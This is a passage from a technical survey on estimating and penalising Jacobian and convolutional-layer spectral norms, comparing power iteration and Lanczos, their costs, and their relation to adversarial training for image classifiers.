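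The error of the near-exact estimate fell quickly with more rounds, and the product bound was much further from the true norm. The two error curves come from different networks, each trained with its own penalty, so the product bound was far too high even in a network trained to keep its layer norms small.

The layer penalty gets a more accurate estimate from each round than the near-exact method does. Yoshida and Miyato keep the vector $v$ for each layer from one update to the next, and since the weights change only slightly in between, a single round per update keeps refining the same estimate. The near-exact method starts from a new random vector for every image, so a single round refines each estimate only once. More rounds, or a faster method such as Lanczos iteration, would improve the estimate but would require more matrix-vector products.

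## How many iterations a near-exact norm needs, and what they cost

Each additional power iteration requires two matrix-vector products per training example. Whether the extra accuracy changes the trained network depends largely on how many outputs it has.

### Counting matrix-vector products

Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* that one product with the Jacobian or its transpose takes roughly as much compute as one backward pass. The table gives the number of products per update for a batch of $B$ images, a network with $m$ outputs and $T$ rounds of power iteration. It excludes the compute needed to differentiate the result with respect to the weights.

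| Quantity | Products | $B = 128$, 10 outputs | $B = 128$, 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layer norms, one round | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Squared Frobenius norm, one random projection | $B$ | 128 | 128 |
| Jacobian norm, one round | $2TB$ | 256 | 256 |
| Jacobian norm, five rounds | $2TB$ | 1,280 | 1,280 |
| Full Jacobian | $mB$ | 1,280 | 128,000 |

The first row is so small because multiplying every weight matrix and its transpose by one vector takes about as much computation as a forward and backward pass on a single example in a fully connected network. For convolutional layers, there are several methods that require different amounts of computation.

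With ten classes, five rounds of power iteration take as much computation as the full Jacobian, which gives the norm exactly, so power iteration is the worse choice if it needs more than five rounds. With 1,000 classes, the full Jacobian takes a hundred times as much computation as five rounds. Even one round adds about as many passes as ordinary training takes, although Johansson and colleagues found that this added little time for LeNet.

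The layer penalty needs only one round because it reuses each layer's vector, a technique now also used in language model training. *PC Layer* (2026) calls it streaming power iteration and uses it to rescale weight matrices. *Rank-Aware Spectral Bounds on Attention Logits for Stable Low-Precision Training* (2026) applies it to the product of two weight matrices in an attention layer. Each round takes four matrix-vector products with the separate matrices, so the program never forms their product. The singular vectors change slowly, so one round per forward pass is enough. Unlike the product of the two separate norms, the result reflects how the matrices align. The vector can be reused because no activation lies between the two matrices, so their product does not depend on the input.

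The Jacobian depends on the input, so a vector computed for one image is a poor starting point for another. Storing a vector for every training image would take only ten numbers per image for a ten-class classifier, but by the time an image was used again, an epoch of updates would have changed the weights and random cropping would have changed the image.

*On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians* (2026) describes a method for networks that generate images by removing noise. The method carries over a single number instead. It evaluates the network at a second, slightly shifted input and divides the change in the output by the size of the shift, which approximates one Jacobian product. It then updates a running average of the network's response along the direction of the network's current error. This takes little compute, but the response along one direction can be far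 below the largest singular value.

Differentiating the estimate need not take more compute as the number of iterations grows. The program can run the iterations without recording them for differentiation, hold the final vector $v$ fixed, and differentiate only $\|J^{\top}v\|$. If $v$ has converged, this gives the correct gradient of the norm, because a small change in $v$ at a maximum has no first-order effect on $\|J^{\top}v\|$. If $v$ has not converged, the gradient step reduces only a lower bound on the norm, which may be well below the norm itself.

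### The Lanczos algorithm

Let $A = JJ^{\top}$, whose largest eigenvalue is $\sigma_1^2$. Power iteration starts from a vector $v$, computes $Av$, $A^2v$ and so on, and uses only the last vector. The Lanczos algorithm searches all linear combinations of these vectors, including $v$, for the unit vector $q$ with the largest $q^{\top}Aq$.

1. Draw a random unit vector $q_1$.
2. Compute $w = Aq_i$, which takes one product with $J^{\top}$ and one with $J$.
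3. Record $a_i = q_i^{\top}w$. Subtract from $w$ its components along $q_i$ and $q_{i-1}$.
4. Record the length $b_i$ of the remainder and divide by it to get $q_{i+1}$. Repeat from step 2 until there are $k$ vectors.
5. Build a $k \times k$ matrix with the numbers $a_i$ on the diagonal and $b_i$ on either side of it. Its largest eigenvalue is the estimate of $\sigma_1^2$, and the matching eigenvector gives the weights for combining the $q_i$.

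Step 3 needs only two subtractions because $A$ is symmetric, which makes $w$ orthogonal to all earlier vectors apart from rounding errors. A Lanczos step takes the same two products as a round of power iteration, and the eigenvalue problem in step 5 is tiny. For the diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 3 at the start of this reference, two Lanczos steps give exactly 4, while two rounds of power iteration gave 3.92.

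Lanczos improves on power iteration by using the intermediate vectors that power iteration discards, as *Improved Analyses of the Randomized Power Method and Block Lanczos Method* (2015) notes of a closely related method. Every combination of these vectors has the form $p(A)v$ for some polynomial $p$. Power iteration always uses $p(x) = x^k$, whereas Lanczos can use any polynomial of the same degree, including one that stays small over the whole range of unwanted eigenvalues and rises steeply just above it.

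Suppose the second eigenvalue is 90% of the first. Ten multiplications by $A$ shrink the second component by a factor of $1/0.9^{10} \approx 2.9$ relative to the first. The best degree-ten polynomial in $A$, a rescaled Chebyshev polynomial, shrinks every component after the first by a factor of at least 349 relative to the first.

### How the number of steps grows with the matrix

Among the $n$ singular directions that the matrix does not map to zero, the leading one holds on average only $1/n$ of a random starting vector's squared length. For a classifier's Jacobian, $n$ is at most the number of classes, however many pixels the image has.

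Suppose one singular value is 1 and all the others are 0.5, and the starting vector has equal components along all $n$ singular directions. After two rounds of power iteration, the leading direction accounts for 97% of the vector's squared length if $n = 10$, but only 8% if $n = 3{,}072$. Two more rounds raise the share for $n = 3{,}072$ to 96%. A larger matrix needs more rounds, but the number grows only with the logarithm of $n$.

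*Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing* (Epperly, Kressner and Nakatsukasa, 2026) shows that, in general, power iteration takes roughly $\log n$ steps to estimate the spectral norm within a constant factor. Lanczos is faster asymptotically but also takes a number of steps proportional to $\log n$ in the worst case, and no method that uses only matrix-vector products can avoid this growth. The Frobenius norm is easier because about ten random vectors estimate it within a modest factor at any size, and a computer can process them all at once.

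For high accuracy, the gap between the methods widens. To bring the relative error in the largest eigenvalue down to $\varepsilon$, power iteration may need on the order of $(\log n)/\varepsilon$ steps. *Dimension-independent eigenvalue approximation for sparse matrices* (2026) proves that Lanczos succeeds within

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{8\varepsilon}}\,\log\frac{4}{c}$$

steps, where $c$ is the share of the start's squared length that lies along the leading direction. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, which means an error of about 0.5% in the norm, and $c = 1/3{,}072$, this guarantees success after 34 steps. If half of the start already lies along the leading direction, eight steps are enough. The $\log n$ disappears when the program has a good starting vector, which the layer penalty has at every update and the Jacobian penalty does not.

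### Jacobian and Hessian penalties on ResNet-18

In *Generalizing and Improving Jacobian and Hessian Regularization*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2022) tested whether training with Lanczos produces better networks than training with power iteration. They trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with penalties on the Jacobian, which has 10 or 100 rows, and on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input, which has 3,072 rows and columns for these images. They used softplus, a smooth approximation to ReLU, because all second derivatives of a ReLU network's outputs are zero inside each linear region.

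Both algorithms started with two iterations. Each time the learning rate fell, the number of iterations doubled, to 4, 8 and finally 16, and the penalty became stronger. A third method used a single random projection to penalise the squared Frobenius norm. The table gives percentage accuracy on unaltered images and then under a 20-step PGD attack, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Jacobian, CIFAR-10 | Jacobian, CIFAR-100 | Hessian, CIFAR-10 | Hessian, CIFAR-100 |
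|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 93.3 / 0.0 | 73.7 / 0.0 | 93.3 / 0.0 | 73.7 / 0.0 |
| Random projection | 60.1 / 30.1 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 38.5 / 30.0 | 13.4 / 8.2 |
| Random projection, a tenth of the weight | 92.5 / 14.2 | 69.9 / 5.9 | 84.8 / 19.5 | 61.9 / 10.1 |
| Power iteration | 75.9 / 45.6 | 37.4 / 20.2 | 70.2 / 34.8 | 43.1 / 17.3 |
| Lanczos | 75.6 / 45.7 | 38.2 / 21.1 | 73.4 / 38.5 | 46.2 / 19.6 |

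For the Jacobian on CIFAR-10, the two algorithms produced equally good networks. On CIFAR-100, Lanczos was ahead by 0.8 and 0.9 points, but power iteration's results varied by 0.7 points between runs, so three runs are too few to establish a difference of that size. For the Hessian, Lanczos was better on both datasets. It led by 3.7 and 2.3 points under attack, well beyond the variation between runs, and was about 3 points more accurate on unaltered images.

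Cui and colleagues attribute this contrast to the size of the matrices. The example with one large singular value supports this explanation. After two rounds, the leading direction makes up nearly all of the vector when there are ten directions, but only a small part when there are 3,072. In the larger case, the gradient mostly lowers singular values that do not determine the norm, and no choice of $\lambda$ corrects that. However, Cui and colleagues compare the accuracy of the trained networks rather than the errors of the two estimates during training, so their explanation remains an inference.

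The Jacobian computation on CIFAR-10 used far more iterations than necessary. Sixteen iterations take 32 products per image, while ten backward passes would have produced the entire matrix. In exact arithmetic, the Lanczos algorithm runs out of new directions after at most ten steps. When the code can't find a new direction, it uses a random vector instead.

The random projection's poor results are weaker evidence against estimation than they appear. Cui and colleagues blame its variance, but they averaged over batches of 512 images. If the images have similar norms, the error of the averaged penalty is only about 6%. An excessive penalty weight is a likelier cause of the collapse on CIFAR-100, where accuracy was 1.0%. A network gets that accuracy by giving the same answer for every image, and such a network has a Jacobian of zero. Cui and colleagues mention that this penalty is much larger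 in magnitude than the others, which is why they also tried a tenth of the weight. A weight between the two might have given a better compromise.

Gradient ascent can also find the vector $v$ that a matrix $A$ stretches most, and an earlier method used it for Hessians. The gradient of $\|Av\|$ with respect to $v$ points along $A^{\top}Av$, the vector that power iteration would compute next. With a large enough step, the two methods are nearly identical, so gradient ascent has no obvious advantage.

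### Time per epoch

Cui and colleagues timed the Hessian penalties on CIFAR-10 with an NVIDIA A100 graphics processor. An epoch with one random projection took 60.2 seconds.

| Iterations | Power iteration | Lanczos |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89.0 s | 89.1 s |
| 4 | 117.9 s | 117.9 s |
| 8 | 175.6 s | 175.6 s |
| 16 | 290.8 s | 291.1 s |

Each iteration adds 14.4 seconds, and the choice of algorithm makes almost no difference to the time. A fixed part of about 60 seconds covers ordinary training and the differentiation of one product. This fits the cost model, in which extra iterations lengthen only the search for the vector.

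Over 100 epochs, the schedule took 2.2 times as long as the random projection, while sixteen iterations throughout would have taken 4.8 times as long. Cui and colleagues therefore saved more than half of the time by using the accurate estimates only in the later stages, when the learning rate was low.

### A wide residual network with a mild penalty

Tsyganov and colleagues compared penalties on different norms of the Jacobian, using WideResNet-16-10, a residual network with unusually wide layers. Estimating the Frobenius norm took one product, and estimating the spectral norm took three. Neither penalty measurably changed accuracy on CIFAR-100, which was 75.5 ± 0.2% without a penalty, 75.7 ± 0.5% with the Frobenius penalty and 75.7 ± 0.3% with the spectral penalty.

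Three products are few for this Jacobian, whose stable rank, $\|J\|_F^2 / \|J\|_2^2$, was 32 without a penalty. The stable rank is 1 when only one singular value is nonzero and at most 100 for a network with 100 outputs. At 32, many directions contribute, so after so few products the spectral penalty probably acted much like the Frobenius penalty. More iterations would make the two penalties differ more, but Cui and colleagues' result on CIFAR-100, with the same number of outputs, suggests that the gain would be small. The strength of the penalty mattered far more. Their Jacobian penalties roughly halved the accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-100 images, whereas those in the WideResNet comparison left it unchanged.

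Changing the norm had a clearer effect than changing the estimate. Tsyganov and colleagues propose penalising the length of the Jacobian's longest column, which is the largest effect that one colour value of one pixel has on the outputs. (They transpose the Jacobian and call this the two-to-infinity norm.) On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, this penalty raised accuracy under a PGD attack from 20.2% to 23.4%, while the spectral penalty gave 20.0%.

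For this other norm, an existing variant of power iteration returns 1 instead of 2 for the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1 in about 30% of random starts, however long it runs. Tsyganov and colleagues use random vectors to find which column is probably the longest, then compute that column's length exactly. Their method uses five products, four of which can run in parallel. The three products for the spectral norm must run one after another, so the number of products alone does not determine the running time.

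### An estimate that errs on the high side

Like power iteration, Lanczos approaches the spectral norm from below. The *JacobianSpectralNorm* routine in deepinv, an imaging library, runs at most ten iterations by default. In its documentation's example, a diagonal matrix with entries from 1 to 50, it returns 49.02 instead of 50. A 2% underestimate is harmless when the norm is used as a penalty, but not when it is used to guarantee stability.

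Naumov, Rakhuba and colleagues (2025), in *On Upper Bounds for the Matrix Spectral Norm*, construct an estimate that is too low only with a small, chosen probability. It uses two independent vectors $X_1$ and $X_2$ of standard normal random numbers:

$$\theta \sqrt{\left(\frac{\|J^{\top}J X_1\|}{\|J X_1\|}\right)^{2} + \|J X_2\|^2} .$$

This takes the three products $JX_1$, $J^{\top}(JX_1)$ and $JX_2$. The first term is one round of power iteration, which is accurate when one singular value dominates. The second term averages to the squared Frobenius norm, so it is large when many singular values contribute, which is when the first term may be far too low. The safety factor $\theta$ is 1.40 for a failure probability of 10%, 1.76 for 5%, 3.00 for 1% and 6.45 for 0.1%. These values hold for any matrix, whatever its singular values.

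The guarantee can make the estimate very loose. Naumov and colleagues tested it at the 5% level on matrices with norm 1. When one singular value was 1 and ten others were 0.1, the average error was 0.97, so the estimate was about twice the true norm. The average error was 25.8 for the Jacobian of a single convolutional layer with a stable rank of about 220. A bound based on the Lanczos algorithm was tighter for this Jacobian.

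For whole classifiers, the looseness should be smaller. It is roughly at most $\theta\sqrt{1 + \rho}$, where $\rho$ is the stable rank. At the 5% level, this limit is about 6 for any ten-class network and about 10 for the WideResNet with a stable rank of 32.

A failure probability of 5% per image still allows 2,500 failures among 50,000 images. Repeating the estimate independently and keeping the largest result reduces this probability quickly, because the largest is too low only if all the estimates are. Five repetitions, or 15 products per image, bring the chance of any failure among 50,000 images below 2%. The guarantee then covers the Jacobian at those images, but not at inputs between them.

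As a penalty, the formula has little advantage over simpler ones. The factor $\theta$ only rescales $\lambda$, and when many singular values contribute, the second term makes the formula nearly a Frobenius penalty.

### Applying the penalty at intervals

A program can also save time by computing the penalty less often, which *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (2019) calls lazy regularization. The paper trains an image generator against a discriminator, a network that classifies images as real or generated. The program computes the discriminator's penalty at every 16th update and the generator's at every 8th, and multiplies each penalty by its interval to keep the average effect on the weights the same. *ROAD* (2026) still uses this practice, penalising a Jacobian at every 16th update with one random vector per image.

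In *Model-Aware Regularization for Deep Learning Approaches to Inverse Problems*, Amjad, Lyu and Rodrigues (2020) trained a network to reconstruct MRI scans from incomplete measurements, penalising the Jacobian norm in only 10% of updates. Because the output is an image, computing the full Jacobian would take one backward pass per output pixel. With three rounds of power iteration, the penalty still improved the reconstructions from 29.1 to 30.9 decibels in one setting and from 28.8 to 29.3 in another, where higher means closer to the true image. A Frobenius penalty reached 30.8 and 29.0.

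Tsyganov and colleagues applied their column penalty only at every 50th update, or about 1,560 of 78,000 updates at their batch size of 128. The penalty still raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 by up to one point, and the extra training time was negligible.

Computing the norm less often also leaves time for more iterations at each computation. At the speed that Cui and colleagues measured, 16 iterations at every 16th update would take the same 14.4 seconds per epoch as one iteration at every update. This change would gain little for a ten-class Jacobian, because even a few iterations come close to the leading direction. For a Hessian, or a network that outputs images, a few accurate gradients may help more than many that act on the wrong directions, if the larger, less frequent steps do not destabilise training.

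## Adversarial robustness at equal clean accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a network misclassifies it. The standard defence is adversarial training. Before every update, the program attacks the training images in the batch, and the network then learns from the altered images. This amounts to minimising

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\; \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\; \ell\big(f(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big) ,$$

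where $\varepsilon$ is the attacker's budget and a few PGD steps approximate the inner maximum. The defence usually lowers clean accuracy, the accuracy on unaltered images.

Penalties on sensitivity can also trade clean accuracy for robustness, so comparing two methods under attack means little unless both have lost about the same amount of clean accuracy. The networks that Johansson and colleagues attacked differed in how much they had lost. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, largely avoided this difference by tuning a layer penalty and a Jacobian penalty to roughly match the clean accuracy of adversarial training.

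### The matched networks

Roth and colleagues used CIFAR-10 to train a seven-layer convolutional network with batch normalisation and the much larger WideResNet-28-10. They first set the budget for adversarial training to a Euclidean distance of 1.75, the smallest at which a ten-step attack fooled the ordinary network on almost every image. They then tried 14 strengths for each penalty, from $10^{-5}$ to 30, starting from a network that had finished ordinary training. The table gives clean accuracy in per cent.

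| Training | Seven-layer network | WideResNet-28-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.5 | 96.3 |
| Adversarial | 83.6 | 91.8 |
| Jacobian penalty | 84.6 | 91.3 |
| Layer penalty | 81.5 | not listed |

The clean accuracies are only approximately equal, with the layer-penalised network about two points below the adversarially trained one and three below the Jacobian-penalised one. Since the attack budget was large enough to defeat the ordinary network almost completely, these gaps cannot explain much of the difference under attack. The two penalties can be compared directly only on the smaller network, because the list of settings contains no layer-penalised WideResNet.

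### Singular values and accuracy under attack

Roth and colleagues computed all the singular values of the Jacobian of the last hidden layer, rather than of the outputs, for 200 test images and their attacked versions. Compared with ordinary training, adversarial training and the Jacobian penalty both shrank the singular values considerably, while the layer penalty barely changed them.

Accuracy under attack followed the same pattern. The Jacobian-penalised and adversarially trained networks were equally robust on both architectures, while the layer penalty added little robustness. Roth and colleagues plot these accuracies as curves without printing the values, so it is hard to tell how closely the two match. They found similar behaviour on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, and with attacks that limit the change to each pixel.

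Poor estimates of the layer norms do not explain the layer penalty's failure. Roth and colleagues used one round of power iteration per update, as Yoshida and Miyato recommend, and increasing this to ten made no difference.

The layer penalty therefore lowered clean accuracy by 12 points and hardly changed the Jacobian near the data. If it lowered the layer norms, as it is designed to do, it mostly tightened the product bound without making the network less sensitive at the test images.

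The attacks also show why the largest singular values matter. Their changes to the images lined up strongly with the Jacobian's leading singular vectors and less with later ones. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, report a similar concentration in a network for MNIST digits. They computed a few sensitive input directions for each image from the weights and the active units. Removing those directions from successful attacks cut the success rate from 28.0% to 9.2%, whereas removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 25.4%.

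### Why an attack resembles power iteration

Roth and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, adversarial training and the Jacobian penalty are the same method. Suppose the attacker tries to move the network's output as far as possible, so that the attack maximises $\|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|_2$ and the training objective adds this maximum to the ordinary loss. Starting from a random change $\delta_0$, each PGD step does the following:

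1. Run the altered image forward and scale the change in the output to length one: $u \propto f(x+\delta_{k-1}) - f(x)$.
2. Send $u$ backward through the network to get the gradient $J(x+\delta_{k-1})^{\top}u$, and scale it to length one. Call the result $v_k$.
3. Move the image a distance $\alpha$ along $v_k$. If the total change now exceeds the budget, shrink it back to length $\varepsilon$.

Two assumptions turn this into power iteration. If every point within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$ lies in the same linear region, the Jacobian is constant there and the output change is exactly $J(x)\,\delta_{k-1}$. If the step size $\alpha$ is also very large, the new step swamps the old position, and shrinking the total back to the budget leaves $\delta_k = \varepsilon v_k$. The attack then alternates between

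$$u \propto J(x)\,v_{k-1}, \qquad v_k \propto J(x)^{\top}u ,$$

which are the two multiplications of power iteration. The maximum it seeks is $\varepsilon\|J(x)\|_2$, so adding the attack's loss with weight $\lambda$ is the same as adding the Jacobian norm with weight $\lambda\varepsilon$.

In the network worked by hand earlier, take $x = (1, 1)$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Both units stay active within that distance, and the Jacobian is $\mathrm{diag}(3, 2)$. An initial perturbation with equal components changes the output by 0.255. After one very large step the change is 0.286, and after two it is 0.297, close to the maximum of 0.3. With a budget of 2, the attack could cross into the region where $x_1$ is negative. Under the Jacobian's linear approximation, a move of 2 to the left changes the output by 6, but the true change is 3 because the first unit switches off on the way.

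The theorem covers other ways of measuring distance. If $p$ names the norm that limits the change to the image and $q$ the norm that measures the change in the output, the matching penalty is the operator norm

$$\|J\|_{p,q} = \max_{\|v\|_p = 1} \|Jv\|_q , \qquad p, q \in \{1, 2, \infty\} .$$

The spectral norm is the case $p = q = 2$. An attack that limits the change to each pixel separately has $p = \infty$, and computing the norm is then NP-hard for $q = 1$ or $q = 2$. The theorem equates two procedures step by step, and both can miss the maximum. The iterations it covers include the one that Tsyganov and colleagues saw fail on a two-by-two diagonal matrix.

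### The distance between the theorem and the experiment

None of the theorem's conditions held in the main experiments. The attacks maximised the cross-entropy loss instead of the output change. For that loss, the backpropagated vector is the difference between the predicted probabilities and the label, and it need not approach the leading singular vector. The step size was a fifth of the budget, and the budget was large enough to move images across the boundaries of linear regions.

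Roth and colleagues give evidence that this matters little in practice. When they increased the step size in adversarial training, robustness rose at first and then levelled off. Networks trained by either method stayed nearly linear around test images, even in the direction of an attack, up to the budget used in training. Ordinary networks were much less linear, so the Jacobian becomes roughly constant over this distance only because of this training. Early in training, the two methods may push the weights in different directions. Roth and colleagues call extending the proof across region boundaries "highly non-trivial".

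The way they implemented the penalty probably also brings it closer to adversarial training. They describe two versions, the squared Jacobian norm and

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\big\|f(x + \varepsilon v) - f(x)\big\|_2^2 ,$$

where $v$ is the result of power iteration at $x$. The two are equivalent inside one linear region. Roth and colleagues found the second slightly more stable, and their settings for the Jacobian penalty include $\varepsilon = 1.75$, a quantity that only the second version contains. If they used it, the program altered each training image by the attacker's full budget and penalised the actual change in the output. That comes close to adversarial training with a different loss. The results are then good evidence for penalising output changes around the data, but weaker evidence that a small Jacobian norm at the data points is enough by itself.

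### Regions without data

Roth and colleagues argue that global penalties are weak because they do not depend on the data. They give the example of an ideal robust classifier whose output is almost constant within each class's region and changes sharply between regions. These transitions make its Lipschitz constant very large, even though the function is flat at every realistic image. A penalty on a global bound discourages the transitions, which a penalty at the data does not affect. They therefore expect a global penalty to have its largest effect in the empty parts of the input space and a local one to have its largest effect near the data.

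One experiment estimated the size of the network's linear regions by adding random noise to an input and counting the hidden units that kept their state, active or inactive. The inputs were test images and points drawn uniformly at random. Near test images, the Jacobian penalty and adversarial training both increased the share of units that kept their state, which means the linear regions there were larger. At the random inputs, neither method changed this share.

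This supports the prediction for penalties applied at the data. Roth and colleagues draw no conclusion about the layer penalty from the measurement, so the claim that a global penalty uses up its effect in regions without data lacks comparable support. Random inputs also look like static, so they are a poor stand-in for the transitions between classes in the paper's illustration. The size of a linear region does not determine how steep the function is inside it. A more direct test would compute Jacobian norms in a layer-penalised network at blends of images from different classes, as Khromov and Singh did for networks without a layer penalty.

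Misaligned layers, like those in the hand-worked network, could produce the same result even if empty regions played no role. A seven-layer network has many more places where misalignment can occur.

Batch normalisation is a third possible explanation. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that limiting the norms of the convolutions in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 gave less robustness than expected. As the convolutions shrank, the norms of the batch normalisation layers after them grew and cancelled much of the reduction. The seven-layer network also has batch normalisation, and the layer penalty as Roth and colleagues write it covers only the weight matrices. The experiment shows that the layer penalty failed in this setting, but not how much each of the three explanations contributed.

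### Stronger attacks and later tests

Ten PGD steps are a weak test by current standards. Roth and colleagues found that more steps did not change their conclusions, but extra steps do not rule out gradient masking, in which a network's gradients fail to lead the attack to nearby adversarial examples. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) recounts that many defences looked strong because of gradient masking until better attacks broke them. The usual test is now AutoAttack (2020), a fixed set of different attacks.

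AutoAttack can succeed on many more images than other attacks. On an ordinary MNIST network, Johnson and Rim ran PGD 20 times with 1,000 steps each, allowing changes with a norm of up to 10% of the image's norm. PGD succeeded on 9.8% of the images, while AutoAttack succeeded on 28.0%. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a WideResNet-28-10 trained with a fast form of adversarial training had 51.3% accuracy under a 50-step attack and 42.4% under AutoAttack.

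A stronger attack could therefore break the tie between the Jacobian penalty and adversarial training. The negative result for the layer penalty is more certain, because ten PGD steps already defeated that network and a stronger attack would not improve its result.

None of the later tests discussed here applies AutoAttack to networks trained with the penalty of Roth and colleagues. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) ran the closest test, in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*. They trained a Swin Transformer on ImageNet with a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, using only unaltered images, and compared it with three-step adversarial training at nearly equal clean accuracy. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with AutoAttack allowed to change each colour value by up to the stated amount.

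| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8 | 72.0 | 66.2 | 51.6 |
| Adversarial | 77.2 | 72.5 | 67.4 | 56.1 |

The gap grows from 0.4 points at the smallest budget to 4.5 at the largest, as one would expect from a penalty that measures slopes only at the images themselves. However, the adversarial training used a budget of 4/255, and a smaller one might have widened the gap at the small budgets.

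This result weakens one conclusion that Roth and colleagues draw from their theory, that penalising the loss gradient cannot protect well against attacks with many steps. They argue that a single backward pass approximates the leading singular vector poorly. On ImageNet, however, the gradient penalty gave 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training. An attacker wants to change the predicted class, and the direction that does this most easily need not be the one that changes the outputs most. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) had already found that adversarial training was only about five points more robust than a gradient penalty on CIFAR-10 and took more than twice as long.

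The activation function made a large difference. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with ReLU, the gradient penalty sharply lowered clean accuracy and added hardly any robustness. With the smooth GELU instead, the penalty gave almost the same clean and robust accuracy as adversarial training. In a ReLU network, the slope at an image gives no information about the slope beyond the next region boundary. A penalty on the output change over the attacker's full distance also captures changes beyond that boundary, which may be why the ReLU networks of Roth and colleagues trained well.

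Johnson and Rim's own training method shows the limits of local information on a smaller scale. For each hidden layer, they subtract the units' values before ReLU from their values after it, then pass the difference through the remaining layers without applying activations. The penalty is large if adding a multiple of the result to the network's outputs would change the predicted class. Like the Jacobian penalty, it acts on the layers in combination, but it needs no derivatives with respect to the input. Under AutoAttack on MNIST, the method matched 40-step adversarial training for changes of up to 1.2% of the image's length, and three-step adversarial training for changes of up to 2%. It did worse on larger changes, which Johnson and Rim attribute to attacks that leave the linear region around the image.

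Robustness also depends on the strength of the penalty. Tsyganov and colleagues used the power iteration of Roth and colleagues with a penalty too mild to lower clean accuracy on CIFAR-100. Accuracy under a one-step attack was 23.3%, compared with 24.4% without a penalty, a difference within the noise. Roth and colleagues lost nine points of clean accuracy on their smaller network, and Cui and colleagues lost about twice as many, but both gained much more robustness. Comparing all methods at a single clean accuracy therefore misses how robustness changes with the strength of the penalty. A curve of robust against clean accuracy for each penalty would show whether the layer penalty does any better when it is milder.

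The Jacobian penalty also takes much more computation than the layer penalty. Roth and colleagues report that it takes about as much as adversarial training with the same number of steps. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues count two passes through the network per batch for ordinary training and eight for three-step adversarial training, so ten steps would take 22. The layer penalty adds very little to the ordinary two. Anyone with enough computing power for the Jacobian penalty with ten rounds could instead use adversarial training, which researchers have tested far more thoroughly against strong attacks. The Jacobian penalty does have the practical advantage that it does not use labels, so it can also be applied to unlabelled images.

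## Convolutional layers: approximate, bounded and exact norms

The layer penalty takes little computation because it uses only the norm of each weight matrix. For a convolutional layer, even that norm is hard to compute, so the choice between a quick bound and a slow exact value arises again for each such layer.

### The matrix behind a kernel

A convolutional layer slides a window of $k \times k$ pixels over an image and applies the same weights at every position. These weights form the kernel $K$, which has $c_{\text{out}} \times c_{\text{in}} \times k \times k$ entries for $c_{\text{in}}$ input and $c_{\text{out}}$ output channels. Apart from its biases, the layer is linear, so it multiplies an $n \times n$ image by the layer's Jacobian $J$, a matrix with $c_{\text{out}} n^2$ rows and $c_{\text{in}} n^2$ columns. *Fantastic Four* (Singla and Feizi, 2019) gives the size of $J$ for a typical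 first layer on ImageNet as 802,816 by 150,528. Almost all of its about 121 billion entries are zero, and the rest are copies of 9,408 weights.

Yoshida and Miyato avoided this matrix when they introduced the layer penalty, and Miyato and colleagues did the same for spectral normalisation. They rearranged the kernel into a small matrix $T$ with $c_{\text{out}}$ rows and $c_{\text{in}}k^2$ columns and used its norm instead. $T$ describes how the layer acts on one window of the input. Neighbouring windows overlap, so a pixel can contribute to $k^2$ output positions, and the norm of $T$ does not reflect this.

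Take a row of four pixels that wraps around at the ends, one channel, and the kernel $(1, 1, 1)$, which adds each pixel to its two neighbours. Then

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad T = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The norm of $T$ is $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$. $J$ maps an input of four ones to four threes, and its norm is 3. For the kernel $(0, 1, 0)$, which copies its input, both norms are 1.

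For $k \times k$ kernels, the two norms satisfy

$$\|T\|_2 \;\le\; \|J\|_2 \;\le\; k\,\|T\|_2 .$$

The left inequality holds because the output for an image that is zero outside one window includes $T$ applied to that window. The right inequality holds because the squared length of the output is at most $\|T\|_2^2$ times the sum of the squared lengths of all the windows, and that sum counts each pixel at most $k^2$ times. The reshaped norm therefore never exceeds the convolution's true norm, and it underestimates it by a factor of at most 3 for a $3 \times 3$ kernel and 7 for a $7 \times 7$ kernel.

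In a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, the reshaped norm is too low by a factor of 3.9 in the first layer, which has a $7 \times 7$ kernel, and by 1.6 to 2.7 in the $3 \times 3$ layers, according to figures from Singla and Feizi. Dividing a kernel by its reshaped norm therefore doesn't bring the layer's norm down to 1. In a chain of ten $3 \times 3$ layers normalised this way, the product bound could be as high as $3^{10} = 59{,}049$.

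### The Fourier method

If the image wraps around at its edges (circular padding), a wave of one frequency leaves the layer as a wave of the same frequency. The layer can only mix the channels. Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018), in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, use this to split the huge matrix into small ones. They extend the kernel with zeros to $n \times n$ and take its Fourier transform, which gives one $c_{\text{out}} \times c_{\text{in}}$ matrix $P_{uv}$ for each of the $n^2$ frequencies. The singular values of all these matrices together are exactly those of $J$, so

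$$\|J\|_2 = \max_{u,v} \|P_{uv}\|_2 .$$

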